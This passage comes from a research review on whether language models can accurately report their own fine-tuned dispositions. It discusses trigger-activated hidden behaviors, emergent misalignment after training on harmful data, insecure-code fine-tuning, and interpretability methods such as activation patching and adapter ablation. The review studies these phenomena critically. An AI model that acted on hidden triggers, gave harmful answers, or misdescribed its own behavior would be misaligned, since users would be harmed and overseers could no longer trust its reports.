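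The zeros are no easier to interpret. The models may have had nothing active to report, stored no description, or stored one that only the trigger retrieves. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that self-reports get much worse when a behavior is hidden behind a narrow trigger, but all three possibilities predict that result.

The one Gemma model whose misbehavior also appeared without its trigger had the highest rate. Self-access predicts this, but a Qwen model is a counterexample. Training it on questions answered with the former German names of cities also left traces in its activity on neutral prompts, yet it produced no correct report without help.

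Kutsyk and Zieliński mainly wanted to make such models report more. For each model they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, that pushes the model's internal activity toward the pattern it shows on the fine-tuning data. At two early points in the French training, when the model had barely learned to respond to the code word, the adapter produced hits on at most 8% of questions. Once the model had largely learned the behavior, the rate was above 50%. They see this as a sign that the reports reflect the model's internal state rather than merely repeat the data. But further training strengthens both a stored description and a disposition, so the rise fits either explanation.

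The content of these reports is more informative. Reports that were otherwise correct often named a false trigger, such as a user's greeting in Spanish. If the models were reading a complete conditional tendency ("I answer in French when I see this word"), they should have got the condition right too. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests whether a model can name its own trigger when the prompt does not contain it. R-SFT, a form of fine-tuning intended to produce this ability, was not enough.

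#### When the switch also controls the report

In Šekrst's experiments, self-description changed with the hidden markers that show a chat model whose turn it is. The final OLMo 2 model referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of its continuations with the markers and 5.2% without them. When asked directly whether it was conscious, it answered yes in 8.0% of cases with the markers and 32.4% without them. The markers carry no information about consciousness, but they trigger a trained way of speaking about oneself. A code word could likewise trigger a stored description of risk-taking.

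Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence of a state only if either no stage of training made that wording the model's default or the report demonstrably depends on the state. To show dependence, researchers must identify the state without relying on the reports, then change it while keeping the prompt the same. With a trigger, researchers can identify the state from the model's choices, which show whether the disposition is active, but they can't keep the prompt the same because the trigger is part of it.

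### Separate conversations and a common origin

Another way to limit the influence of behavior on a report is to keep the two in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* with eleven models and four tasks, which measured risk-taking (a card game), honesty (factual questions with confidence ratings), sycophancy (moral dilemmas in which someone else disagrees with the model), and implicit bias (a test of stereotyped word associations).

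The questionnaires came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's attitudes, social pressures and sense of control shape their intentions, and that intentions shape actions. Each questionnaire concerned one of two opposing policies, such as cautious or bold play in the card game. Varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt gave about 54 observations per model on each task. The table shows average correlations within models.

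| Task | Report and behavior, same conversation | Report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The sycophancy result reveals a risk for every design in this field. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in both settings (0.59), but their behavior was not. A questionnaire earlier in the conversation had apparently changed how the models behaved, so the causal diagram is missing an arrow from report to behavior. Collecting reports and measuring behavior in separate conversations removes that arrow, a precaution Plunkett and colleagues had already taken.

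Using separate conversations does not remove the disposition, because it is still in the weights. The remaining correlation of 0.53 for honesty is therefore compatible with both self-access and learned self-description. This correlation also depends on a few models. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

Kocielnik's team included implicit bias partly as a negative control, because a questionnaire about deliberate intentions should not predict automatic associations in the usual way. Stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. The researchers had allowed for this reversal, which sometimes occurs in people who try to suppress a bias. Since the questionnaire hardly affected the associations, they inferred that report and behavior could be related only through a common origin in training.

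That inference goes too far, because the behavior may still affect the report even if the report does not affect the behavior. Researchers want to measure that effect, arrow b. Training also cannot directly explain differences among a model's 54 observations, because they all come from the same trained weights.

The scoring may have created the correlation. The researchers adjusted the sign of each behavior score to match the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose a model's bias score is 0.5 in every condition, and it rates its intention at 6 for the unbiased policy and 2 for the intuitive one. If the adjustment turns the scores into −0.5 and 0.5 respectively, intention and behavior correlate at −1 although the bias never changed. This would also explain why the adjusted behavior agreed almost perfectly between the two settings. The negative correlation remained in a check that contrasted the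 two policies, but that check addressed differences in how models use rating scales, not the sign adjustment. A common origin in training is still plausible, since developers do train models to express unbiased intentions, but this correlation is poor evidence for it.

### The experiment that remains to be done

Researchers have compared self with other, asked about triggered behaviors without the trigger, and separated reports from behavior. Nobody seems to have combined the first two in one model with a randomly chosen disposition, so the two-by-two design is still a proposal, as are the following safeguards.

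The disposition should not be visible in the answer. A model replying in French could use its own text to report that it is writing French, whereas a number on a risk scale reveals much less about the disposition behind it. The disposition should also be one that the model reports reasonably well when it is active. This is not guaranteed, since *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that self-reports can fail to match behavior after some kinds of fine-tuning.

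Researchers could train some copies of a model to be bold after the code word and others to be cautious, so that a general tendency to give high ratings would cancel out. They would first have to confirm that the code word switches the disposition on and off in the models' choices.

Researchers could check whether the code word also controls memory by adding a harmless fact, such as a nickname for the assistant, to the triggered examples. If the model can still give the nickname without the code word but no longer calls itself bold, the code word probably doesn't block everything learned alongside it. It might still control the description of risk in particular, so a fall in the self-report would still be weaker evidence for self-access than it appears.

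A self-report that stays the same would be easier to interpret if the question were clearly about the present. Researchers could ask the model to predict its next choice between two lotteries, rather than to describe its character, and then offer it those lotteries without the code word. Suppose the model had learned to be bold only after the code word. If it predicted a bold choice and then made a cautious one, its prediction probably came from a stored description.

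## Changing behavior while the supervision of self-reports stays fixed

A code word may activate a stored description along with the disposition. Researchers can instead change the behavior through training, while leaving every self-report example in the training data describing the earlier behavior. Reports that draw on current behavior will then follow the change despite those examples, whereas reports that only repeat the examples will be out of date.

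Binder and colleagues tried a version of this design with a retrained GPT-4o, and Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) later made it systematic in *Introspective Coupling*.

### Training on descriptions of an earlier model

The models in this study explain how one part of a prompt, the cue, affects an answer. In the simplest task, the prompt is a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers record the model's answer with and without the hint, and construct the correct explanation from the two answers. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer to B. They then show the model the question with the hint, ask how its answer would change without the hint, and train it to give that explanation.

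Training on explanations also tends to disturb the answers themselves. Guo's team therefore minimize a sum of two terms:

loss = explanation error + λ × change in behavior

The explanation error is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the recorded explanation. The change in behavior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. This second term, called behavioral regularization, reduces the drift in behavior but does not eliminate it. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments.

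The remaining drift makes the test possible. Suppose the trained model now answers B whether or not it sees the hint. The correct explanation is now that removing the hint would change nothing, but the label from the original model is still "would change to B". The researchers can check which of the two explanations the model gives.

They did this for three tasks with Qwen3-8B, using prompts kept out of training. The last column covers only cases where the old label and the current behavior disagreed.

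| Task | Cue | Explanation favored current behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 14,042 knowledge questions | A hint naming one option | 79% |
| Judging the conduct described in 24,966 Reddit posts | An instruction that frames the story | 82% |
| Refusing or accepting about 23,400 harmless and harmful requests | A statement of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | 63% |

Explanations unrelated to either version of the behavior would favor each about half the time, and a perfect copy of the labels would favor the old version every time. The refusal result is the weakest, but refusal is also harder to measure, because the model writes a free-form response and another model judges whether it is a refusal. Errors in that judgment would create false disagreements and pull the figure toward 50%.

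This comparison is equivalent to comparing target weights with learned weights in the experiment with random preferences, where noisy estimates of behavior could hide self-access. Noise is a much smaller problem for the hint task because each multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

### Ruling out an easier target

The trained model's explanations matched its current behavior on the hint task about 88% of the time and matched the old labels 78.5% of the time. Without explanation training, the original model scored only 14–18% across the three tasks, even with a few examples in the prompt.

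The current behavior might have become easier to describe. For instance, if the model had stopped following hints, "would not change" would always be right. Guo and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they tested whether the trained model could identify both changes and non-changes. It scored above 88% on each with a measure that penalizes misses and false alarms. Second, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's behavior and on correct explanations of it. This copy matched the first model's explanations only 78.5% of the time, about ten points below what the first model achieved for itself with outdated labels.

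The copy is a better outsider than most of those in earlier experiments because it has the same pretraining as its target. But its own behavior also drifted during training, and its explanations fitted that new behavior better than the behavior it had learned to explain. Its shortfall was therefore not only due to ignorance of the target, since some of its errors were probably correct statements about itself.

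The advantage conflicts with the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that a second model explained the effects of prompt edits as well as the target did. Self-simulation could account for the difference, since simulating a one-letter answer is much easier than simulating the long responses in that study.

A single unintended effect of training could also have changed both the answers and the explanations. Suppose training makes the model more confident that B is correct. It will then resist the hint, and its explanation may change too because it uses the same knowledge of the question. This is the awkward case in which one stored item affects both the answer and the explanation. It would still count as self-access in the broad sense if removing the item changed both.

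Drift within shared weights doesn't automatically produce this agreement, however. When the researchers removed the behavioral regularization, the model's behavior drifted much further. During training on the hint task, its answers agreed with the original model's about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% under regularization. Its explanations now matched the old labels better than they matched its current behavior. Unlike the drift under regularization, this drift almost entirely affected answers given with the hint, so the reversal may depend on which answers changed as well as on how many.

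### How wrong the labels can be

Guo's team propose that explanations follow current behavior when the labels stay close enough to that behavior throughout training. Their first evidence comes from varying λ. The advantage for current behavior appeared once λ reached about 0.005, the same value at which the model's answers began to stay much closer to the original ones.

In a more direct test, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behavior and the rest were random wrong alternatives. Explanations followed current behavior when at least 70% of the labels were right, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. The model's agreement with its original behavior stayed at roughly 50% throughout, so closeness to the labels mattered more than closeness to the original model.

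The threshold of 0.7 depends on the training setup. The researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times higher than usual here, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage. The design is also easier than the main one, since most of the labels at 0.7 described the model's current behavior. It measures how much error the training tolerates, and provides less evidence about what happens when the labels go out of date.

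In a harder test, Guo's team replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, while still regularizing behavior toward the original Qwen. The correct explanations for the two models agreed in only 53% of cases. Even when all the labels came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behavior better than Llama's behavior or the original Qwen's. However, accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

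This is strong evidence against simple copying, because nearly half of the labels were wrong for the model that learned from them. It also fits poorly with the 0.7 threshold, because the trained Qwen's explanations still followed its own behavior even though that behavior agreed with Llama's only about 55% of the time. Llama's labels may do less harm than random errors because they follow consistent patterns, or the lower learning rate may have limited the harm.

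The effect of the learning rate also counts against the hypothesis. Raising the rate made behavior drift further from the labels, which should have weakened the advantage for current behavior, but the advantage grew. At the lowest rate tested, there was none. Part of the growth may be arithmetic. The advantage is the share of cases in dispute multiplied by how much more often the explanation favors current behavior in those cases, so a model that drifts further can show a larger advantage. But the hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when the drift is large, and it did not. Guo's team treat the result as counter-evidence and do not explain it.

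### Changing the answer and the explanation from inside

If the explanation uses the computation that produces the answer, changing that computation should change both the answer and the explanation. Guo's team tested this with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. They paired prompts that had the same hint but led to different answers and explanations. They copied activity between the prompts in each pair, one layer and one word at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation toward those of the other prompt.

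The correlation between the two effects across positions was 0.89 in the regularized model, 0.527 in the model without regularization, and about 0.20 in the original model. The unregularized model is a better comparison than the original, which could hardly explain its answers at all. The unregularized model had learned to give explanations that often matched the old labels, but it relied much less than the regularized model did on the activity that determined its answers.

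A high correlation could still arise if two separate computations started from the same reading of the question. The prompt for the explanation contains the original question and hint, so anything that changes how the model reads them could affect both outputs. The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give *without* the hint, which the explanation also has to include. Patching moved that answer and the explanation together only in one direction, from prompts where removing the hint changed the answer to prompts where it did not. The effects were also smaller overall, and the researchers note that this version of the experiment is noisier because the two prompts do not share the patched words.

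### Behavior-only data as an instrument

So far, behavior changed as a side effect of training on explanations. In a further set of experiments, Guo's team changed it deliberately by adding data that contained ordinary questions or conversations but no explanations. Such data can serve as an instrument. Let Z be the presence of the added data, L the fixed explanation labels, B the behavior and R the explanation:

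B = πZ + u

R = bB + cL + γZ + v

A model trained with the added data differs from one trained without it by π in behavior and by bπ + γ in explanation. Both models are trained on the same labels, so the labels' bypass, c, cancels out. The Wald ratio is b + γ/π, and the only remaining bypass is γ, any direct effect of the added data on the explanation.

This improves on the random-preference experiment, where the data that instilled the preferences could also have taught the model descriptions of them. That concern now applies only to the added data. It remains because a model can learn a self-description from data that contains no self-reports.

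#### Questions about nothing

The cleanest of these experiments used invented multiple-choice questions about fictitious science, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with options like "Rulven-di" and "Tilmare-zi". A model has no prior knowledge of these topics, so its behavior must come from the added training. The researchers trained Qwen on the answers to one set of these questions and held out another. The explanation training still used only real questions with hints.

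| Invented questions | Trained on answers? | Trained on explanations? | Accuracy of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Yes | No | 90.5% |
| Second set | No | No | 79.8% |

A model with the same explanation training but no invented questions explained this model's behavior only at chance, so relevance is clear, and general skill at explaining hints is not enough to explain that behavior.

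The direct route is hard to rule out for the first set. Training taught the model that the specimen's label is "Tilmare-zi", and when the researchers ask what it would answer without a misleading hint, it may just recall that fact. But it would presumably recall the same fact to answer the question itself. Behavior and explanation would then depend on the same stored fact, and changing what the model learned would change both. If the model also learned the trained answers almost perfectly, a report that follows the data would be nearly identical to one that follows behavior, as in the random-preference design when a was 1.

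The second set is more informative despite its lower accuracy. The model had never seen answers to these questions, so it could not have memorized them in training. Its choices were spread almost evenly over the four options when it had no hint, and it usually followed a hint when given one. If it always said that its answer would change without the hint, it would be right about 75% of the time, because a randomly chosen hint matches the model's own choice in a quarter of cases. But a full explanation must also name the answer the model would have given, and a guess would be right only about a quarter of the time. The simplest explanation for the 79.8% accuracy is self-simulation, in which the model works out its own choice while ignoring the hint.

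Training on the first set might instead have taught the model some odd rule for choosing among nonsense words and, separately, a way to predict the results of that rule. The comparison model can't rule this out because it had no training on nonsense. A better comparison would be a second copy with the same explanation training and the same invented answers, but a different random seed. If the two copies chose different answers to the second set, and each explained its own choices better than the other's, a shared rule would not be enough to explain the result.

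#### Ordinary training data

Guo's team also added more realistic data, combining the hint task with ordinary user conversations or with unusually warm and empathetic replies, and the refusal task with general web text or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. Behavior changed in all four cases. Each model's explanations fitted its new behavior better than its original behavior. They also fitted the new behavior better than explanations from a model without the added data did.

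The direct route looks more plausible here. Warm replies may make a model more likely to agree with users and also strengthen its picture of the assistant as agreeable. The model might then say more often that a hint had changed its answer. This general belief could raise accuracy without giving the model any information about *which* answers had changed. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model with a guesser that says "would change" at the same overall rate, but on randomly chosen questions. Any accuracy beyond the guesser's would have to come from the individual questions, either through the model's behavior or some other cue that predicts it.

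### From one answer to a disposition

Self-simulation is enough to explain most of these results. The model has the whole original input in its context when it generates the explanation, so it can compute its answer with and without the hint and compare the two. The explanation then depends on the model's current behavior, but producing it doesn't require any information about the model's general tendency to follow hints.

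Blandfort and Pawar have direct evidence that predicting one's next response and describing one's general tendencies are different abilities. They trained models on 30,000 examples to predict properties of their next response, as Binder's team had done. On new prompts of this kind, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B from 34.2% to 70.2%. When the researchers asked the same models how they tended to behave across a class of situations, the correlation between reports and behavior barely changed for Llama (0.18 to 0.19) and rose only slightly for Qwen (0.13 to 0.20).

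They also ran something close to the fixed-label experiment for a disposition. They measured how often a model answered "yes" to groups of questions and trained it to state that rate. They tested how well its statements predicted its bias toward "yes", meaning how much more often it endorses a behavior when "yes" expresses the endorsement than when "no" does. Training shifted this bias, so the predictions could match either the bias recorded before training or the new one. Two of the four models changed too little to distinguish these. Gemma's predictions correlated with the two versions at 0.942 and 0.949, and DeepSeek's at 0.713 and 0.719. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fitted the old behavior (0.949) better than the new (0.851).

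Llama changed the most, but its result is unclear. In Blandfort and Pawar's table, the correlation is 0.934 with the new behavior and 0.736 with the old. Yet they write that the model partly describes its former self, which would require the correlation with the old behavior to be higher. In the least ambiguous case, a report about a disposition stayed closer to its old supervision than to current behavior.

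This experiment used LoRA adapters, which may matter. In most of Guo's experiments, training could adjust every weight in the model. With adapters on the hint task, the advantage for current behavior depended on the adapter's rank, which sets how many independent changes it can make to each layer. The advantage was absent or slightly reversed at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and grew as the rank increased to 256. Behavior still drifted with the small adapters, so a lack of disagreement can't explain the difference. Many experiments on instilled dispositions use small adapters, including the repeat of the risk experiment by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues. Those models may have learned to describe themselves in a different way from Guo's.

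The effect also appeared on the hint task in Llama-3.1-8B, two other sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It may still depend on the type of task, since Guo's team trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues point to an earlier method by Hase and Potts that improved explanations by 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

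### Misalignment and realignment

Vaugrante and colleagues studied models' tendency to give harmful answers, but they did not hold anything fixed. They retrained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia answers, first wrong and then correct, or 6,000 coding examples, first insecure and then secure. Before retraining, the models' average harmfulness was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rated their own harmfulness at 0.02.

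| Model and data | Harmfulness after harmful training | Harmfulness after corrective training | Self-rating after harmful training | Self-rating after corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Full, code | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Mini, code | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
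| Nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The full-size models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behavior, which looks like good evidence for self-access. Across all 15 versions of the models, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues concede that models may have learned to call themselves misaligned without introspection, but they see the reversal after corrective training as a sign of a consistent internal representation.

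The reversal adds little to the causal argument because the corrective data are just a further change to the common cause, the training data. If the training data change by ΔD, the self-rating changes by (ab + c)ΔD, so reversing the data reverses the rating even when b is zero. A second round of training would distinguish the explanations only if it changed behavior while leaving the data's direct effect on the ratings unchanged.

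Results from the smaller models give some reason to suspect that direct effect. GPT-4.1 mini was about equally harmful after wrong trivia (0.60), insecure code (0.56) and corrected trivia (0.52), but it rated its own harmfulness at 0.59, 0.24 and 0.26 respectively. Corrective training on code made it less harmful but slightly raised its self-rating.

Geneticists compare Wald ratios from variants that work through different biological paths, and we can do the same here by treating each dataset as a separate instrument. For the mini model, the change in self-rating divided by the change in harmfulness was 1.1 for wrong trivia and 0.5 for insecure code. In the corrective round, it was 4.1 for trivia and −0.3 for code. If all four datasets affected the ratings only through harmfulness, and the effect were linear, these ratios should be similar. The 4.1 is unreliable because harmfulness changed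 so little, but the other three ratios also differ. Part of the disagreement may come from the harmfulness score, which counts only the worst of ten responses and so could hide differences in how often a model misbehaves.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found a sharper split with six harmful datasets and one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Models trained on harmful security or legal data chose the aligned system every time. Yet all five models gave harmful answers to 87% to 97% of test questions when the researchers counted the worst of ten attempts at each question.

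In the same experiments, the researchers also trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but they were about as harmful. The extra data therefore changed the self-reports but barely changed measured behavior, which is the effect a bypass would have.

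A stricter version of the realignment experiment could build on Guo's design. Researchers could record a harmful model's ratings of its own harmfulness, then keep training it to give those ratings while adding corrective data that contain no self-reports. If the ratings still fell as the model's behavior improved, they would have changed despite training to keep them fixed. The corrective data could still affect the ratings directly, so researchers would need to try several kinds and check whether the ratings fell in proportion to the improvement in behavior each time.

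## Tracing behavior and self-report to shared components inside the model

Retraining adjusts many weights at once, so it can change a model's self-report through several causal pathways. Interventions made after training are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and stores everything the model learns in a separate set of added weights. Researchers can then remove part of the adapter and check whether the model's choices, its self-report or both return to what they were before fine-tuning.

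### Switching parts of an adapter off and on

Each layer of a network multiplies its input x by large tables of weights. If W is one such table, an adapter adds a second product:

output = Wx + PQx

P and Q are much smaller than W, and their shared dimension is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, Q measures how far the input points in one direction, and P adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. This is close to a steering vector, except that a steering vector has a fixed strength.

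Removing part of an adapter, called ablation, tests whether the model needs that part. Switching on one part alone tests whether it is enough. If removing one part stops a model from choosing risky lotteries but the model still calls itself bold, the description must come from somewhere else. If the risky choices and the self-description both disappear, they may depend on the same component, but the removed part could also have contained two unrelated components. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, argue more generally that tests of introspection are only as good as their interventions are precise.

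### One direction for both choices and reports

The smallest possible component is a single direction. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors for Gemma 3 12B using only examples of risky or safe choices, and added each vector just before the model's answer. The steered models described their own attitude to risk at least as well as models with full adapters did.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to two other behaviors, writing insecure code and playing a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word. The table gives the share of answers that graders counted as self-aware.

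| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter's effects | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The directly trained vectors are the most informative, because their training rewarded only the behavior, and a single vector is unlikely to store a self-description separately from the disposition. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its processes use those representations. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the relevant direction, changing both the model's choices and its self-description.

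The vector may still produce the report just by making a particular word more likely. For one question, the model had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety. A vector that makes "risk" more likely might produce the same answer to a question about a stranger's preferences. Asking about other people while the vector is active would be a useful negative control.

Bozoukov's team also tested whether different behaviors share a direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B separately on risky choices and insecure code. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The vectors for risk produced self-aware answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and the vectors for insecure code produced self-aware answers about risk 10% to 11% of the time. The team concludes that self-awareness is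 specific to each domain.

The low similarities are weak evidence for this. Wang's team trained vectors several times for the same task, identifying a mathematical function, and those vectors also had low similarity to one another. The poor transfer is better evidence, but it mainly shows that there is no single "self-aware" direction. There is no reason to expect a vector that makes a model favor risk to also make it call its code insecure. If models have a general ability to report their dispositions, it is probably in the original weights and could work on a different direction for each disposition.

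### Behavior that appears before the report

In the Qwen3-32B run by Atkinson and colleagues, described earlier, the training data contained only choices. After 1,000 training steps the model already chose much as intended, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. It rose to 0.83 by step 3,000. The reports therefore improved later than the choices, whereas the two should improve together if one direction always feeds both.

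The early version therefore counts against the view that the same data always produce the behavior and a stored description of it together, although the description might take longer to form. All the Qwen3 models eventually made choices that correlated with the targets at about 0.9, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report the new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models became negatively correlated with their choices.

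Google's Gemma-4 models did not show the delay. In each of 15 training runs, either accuracy in choosing and reporting rose together or the reports stayed poor. But each run in which the model learned to choose well without reporting its choices well is another example of behavior being learned without accurate self-report.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes another case, in which fine-tuning taught models to avoid certain ingredients. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while a score for stating the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. This case is harder to interpret because stating the constraint means naming an ingredient the model has learned not to mention, so the learned avoidance may itself suppress the report. Fine-tuning also reduced the models' retained third-person knowledge from 93% to 36%, so the decline was not limited to what they said about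 themselves.

Atkinson's team also tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, so it wrote out its thoughts before answering. Its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, with no early collapse. The early version must have contained enough information to work out its preferences, even though it couldn't use it in an immediate answer. It may have written out imagined choices and drawn conclusions from them. That would be self-simulation in text, which fails Lindsey's requirement that the state influence the report only inside the network. The test used a single training run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

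### Where the preferences are stored

Atkinson and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen3-32B by removing their adapters a few layers at a time, starting from either end of the 64-layer network. After each removal, they measured how well the model's choices and reports matched the target weights. The later version responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the early version did. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough in the network for its existing language machinery to use.

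They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which could not report its preferences accurately after normal training. This time they trained only the first 5 to 35 of its 40 layers and froze the rest. The reports were much more accurate when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained than when later layers could change too, and the choices still correlated with the targets at 0.75 or more.

Having fewer trainable weights does not explain the improvement. When the researchers reversed the experiment, freezing the early layers and training only the later ones, the reports were never accurate. Their correlation with the choices was about zero when at least the first 20 layers were frozen, and negative when only the first 5 to 15 were.

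The models learned to make the same choices from the same data, but whether they could describe those choices depended on which layers could change. This is hard to explain if the data automatically produce a description. One simple explanation is that choosing and reporting can use the same stored preference. A late layer can alter the choice between A and B just before the answer, too late for the change to help with a report. Freezing the late layers forces the model to store the preference earlier, where both tasks can use it.

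Interference is another possibility. A lack of information alone can't produce a negative correlation, so something in normal training must have pushed the reports in the wrong direction. Freezing the late layers might have removed that interference and revealed a separate description in the early ones. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the adapter.

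### Estimating the importance of every part

The direct method is activation patching, which Guo and colleagues used to show that answers and explanations can change together. It requires a separate run for each component, which is slow in a large model.

Attribution patching is a faster approximation, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced. It uses the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes when a component's activity changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components at once. Let M be the output score, a the component's activity and δ the change in that activity:

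true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = gradient of M at a × δ

The attribution patching estimate is exact if M is a straight line, but it can be badly wrong if M is curved. Suppose M = a³ and the activity a rises from 0 to 2. The true effect is 8, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching misses important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the later parts of the network rather than in the component itself.

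A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the old and new activity. In the example, the gradient at the midpoint alone gives an estimate of 6, and averaging four evenly spaced gradients gives 7.9.

### Thirty-two pairs of adapters

Atkinson and colleagues used this method to compare models that reported accurately with models that did not. They froze the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B and trained a small new adapter on top of each. Both adapters in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character, with the same data, settings and starting weights. The researchers kept 32 pairs that met three conditions:

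- Both models' choices correlated with the target at 0.9 or more.
- Reports correlated with choices above 0.9 on the late version and below 0.3 on the early one.
- At least 90% of each model's reports were in the required format.

They then turned each small adapter from off to on in seven steps and estimated how much every part contributed to the adapter's effect. They did this once for choices, at the point where the model picks A or B, and once for reports, at the points where it writes the numbers. This gave two lists of scores for each adapter. The cosine similarity between the lists, called attribution similarity, is high if the same parts matter for both tasks.

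| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

The 95% interval for the difference in averages is 0.16 to 0.36. In a check on 10 pairs chosen without the three conditions, the difference was 0.21. The number of steps mattered more. The difference was 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three steps and at least 0.26 with four or more. A cruder version of attribution patching would have missed most of the effect.

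Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and measured their effect on the *other* task. Adapters from accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the full adapter's effect.

Randomly chosen matrices also worked better in the accurate reporters. The researchers see this as a further sign that the two tasks share weights. But the accurate reporters' adapters might instead be more redundant, with each matrix carrying more of the information. Researchers could check this by ranking the matrices on one task and testing them on that same task. If the accurate reporters' adapters still needed far fewer matrices, redundancy would explain part of the 8-to-12-fold difference.

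Two tasks can also share components that are specific to neither. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the most important attention heads and processing blocks for six tasks, some of them closely related, in five models. With one attribution method, removing a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. Individual neurons were much more task-specific.

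Atkinson's design partly avoids this problem because the scores cover only small adapters that had learned about one character. The inaccurate reporters also did the same two tasks with much less overlap, so general-purpose parts can't easily explain the difference between the groups. It would still help to compare the scores for choices with those for an unrelated question about the same character.

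However, every accurate reporter was built on the late version of the model and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the 2,000 extra training steps may have increased both accuracy and overlap without one depending on the other. The researchers therefore also compared 100 characters within the early version. Among these, attribution similarity rose with report accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

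### A common cause that is active at runtime

These experiments support the third explanation mentioned at the start, in which one stored item produces both the choices and the report. Let S be that item:

S = aD + e

B = mS + u

R = nS + v

The training data D affect the report R only through S, so there is no separately stored description. The report does not depend on the behavior B either. The two are correlated because they have a common cause, as in learned self-description, but here that cause is inside the model and still active when the model answers.

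A comparison with a twin model cannot separate this explanation from one in which the report depends on the choosing itself. The accidents of a training run, e, change the stored item and so affect both the choices and the report. If a = 0.8, m = 0.9 and n = 0.7, with variables measured in standard deviations and error terms unrelated to each other, the report's correlation is mn = 0.63 with the model's own behavior and a²mn = 0.40 with the twin's. These figures are almost the same as those for runtime self-access in the earlier example.

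Two interventions together would separate the three explanations:

| | Remove what the choices depend on | Block only its effect on the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stored description | Report stays the same | Report stays the same |
| Shared stored item | Report changes | Report stays the same |
| Report depends on the choosing itself | Report changes | Report changes |

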